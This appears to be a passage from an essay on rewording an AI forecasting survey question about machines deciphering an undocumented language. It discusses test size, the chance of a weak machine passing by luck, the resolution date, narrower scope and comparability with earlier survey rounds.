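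A test as large as 400 sentences is justified because annual repetition gives a weak machine several chances to pass by chance. With 400 sentences, the random error in the score has a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points, if sentences are independent. A machine whose true level is 45 would then have about a 2 per cent chance of passing in any one year, and about a 15 per cent chance of passing at least once in seven years. With only 100 sentences, the standard deviation doubles, and the seven-year chance rises to about 70 per cent. Sentences from one story are not independent, so the true risk is somewhat higher in both cases.

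The respondent would then estimate the probability that a machine scores at least 50 by the end of 2033, the year by which the 2016 respondents gave the milestone an even chance. Anyone could look up the result in January 2034.

Such a precise question would no longer cover feasibility, because a laboratory could have the ability in 2033 and not enter. If the public models fell short, the answer would be "no" even though the original forecast might have been right. A large prize could reduce this risk but not remove it.

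The rewritten question also covers much less. A document of 1,000 sentences is far longer than the Rosetta Stone, so a machine that passed might still fail with a single page. Twenty days is enough for a team to find the main patterns of a language, but Champollion and his colleagues needed decades to decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. A linguist would have to record the stories, divide them into words and choose a spelling before the test began, so the machine would never face a completely undocumented language. No set of conditions is the correct one, and choosing different ones could move the date by years.

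A set of linguistics olympiad puzzles would be an easier substitute to run every year. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (2025) recommends such puzzles as a controlled and well-defined way to test how models generalise, but they are even further from the original question.

Finally, nobody could compare answers to the new wording with those from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in 2019 after changing only one condition. A survey team could avoid it by giving the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the rest. The difference between the two groups' forecast dates would show how much the forecast depends on conditions that the original question left respondents to imagine.
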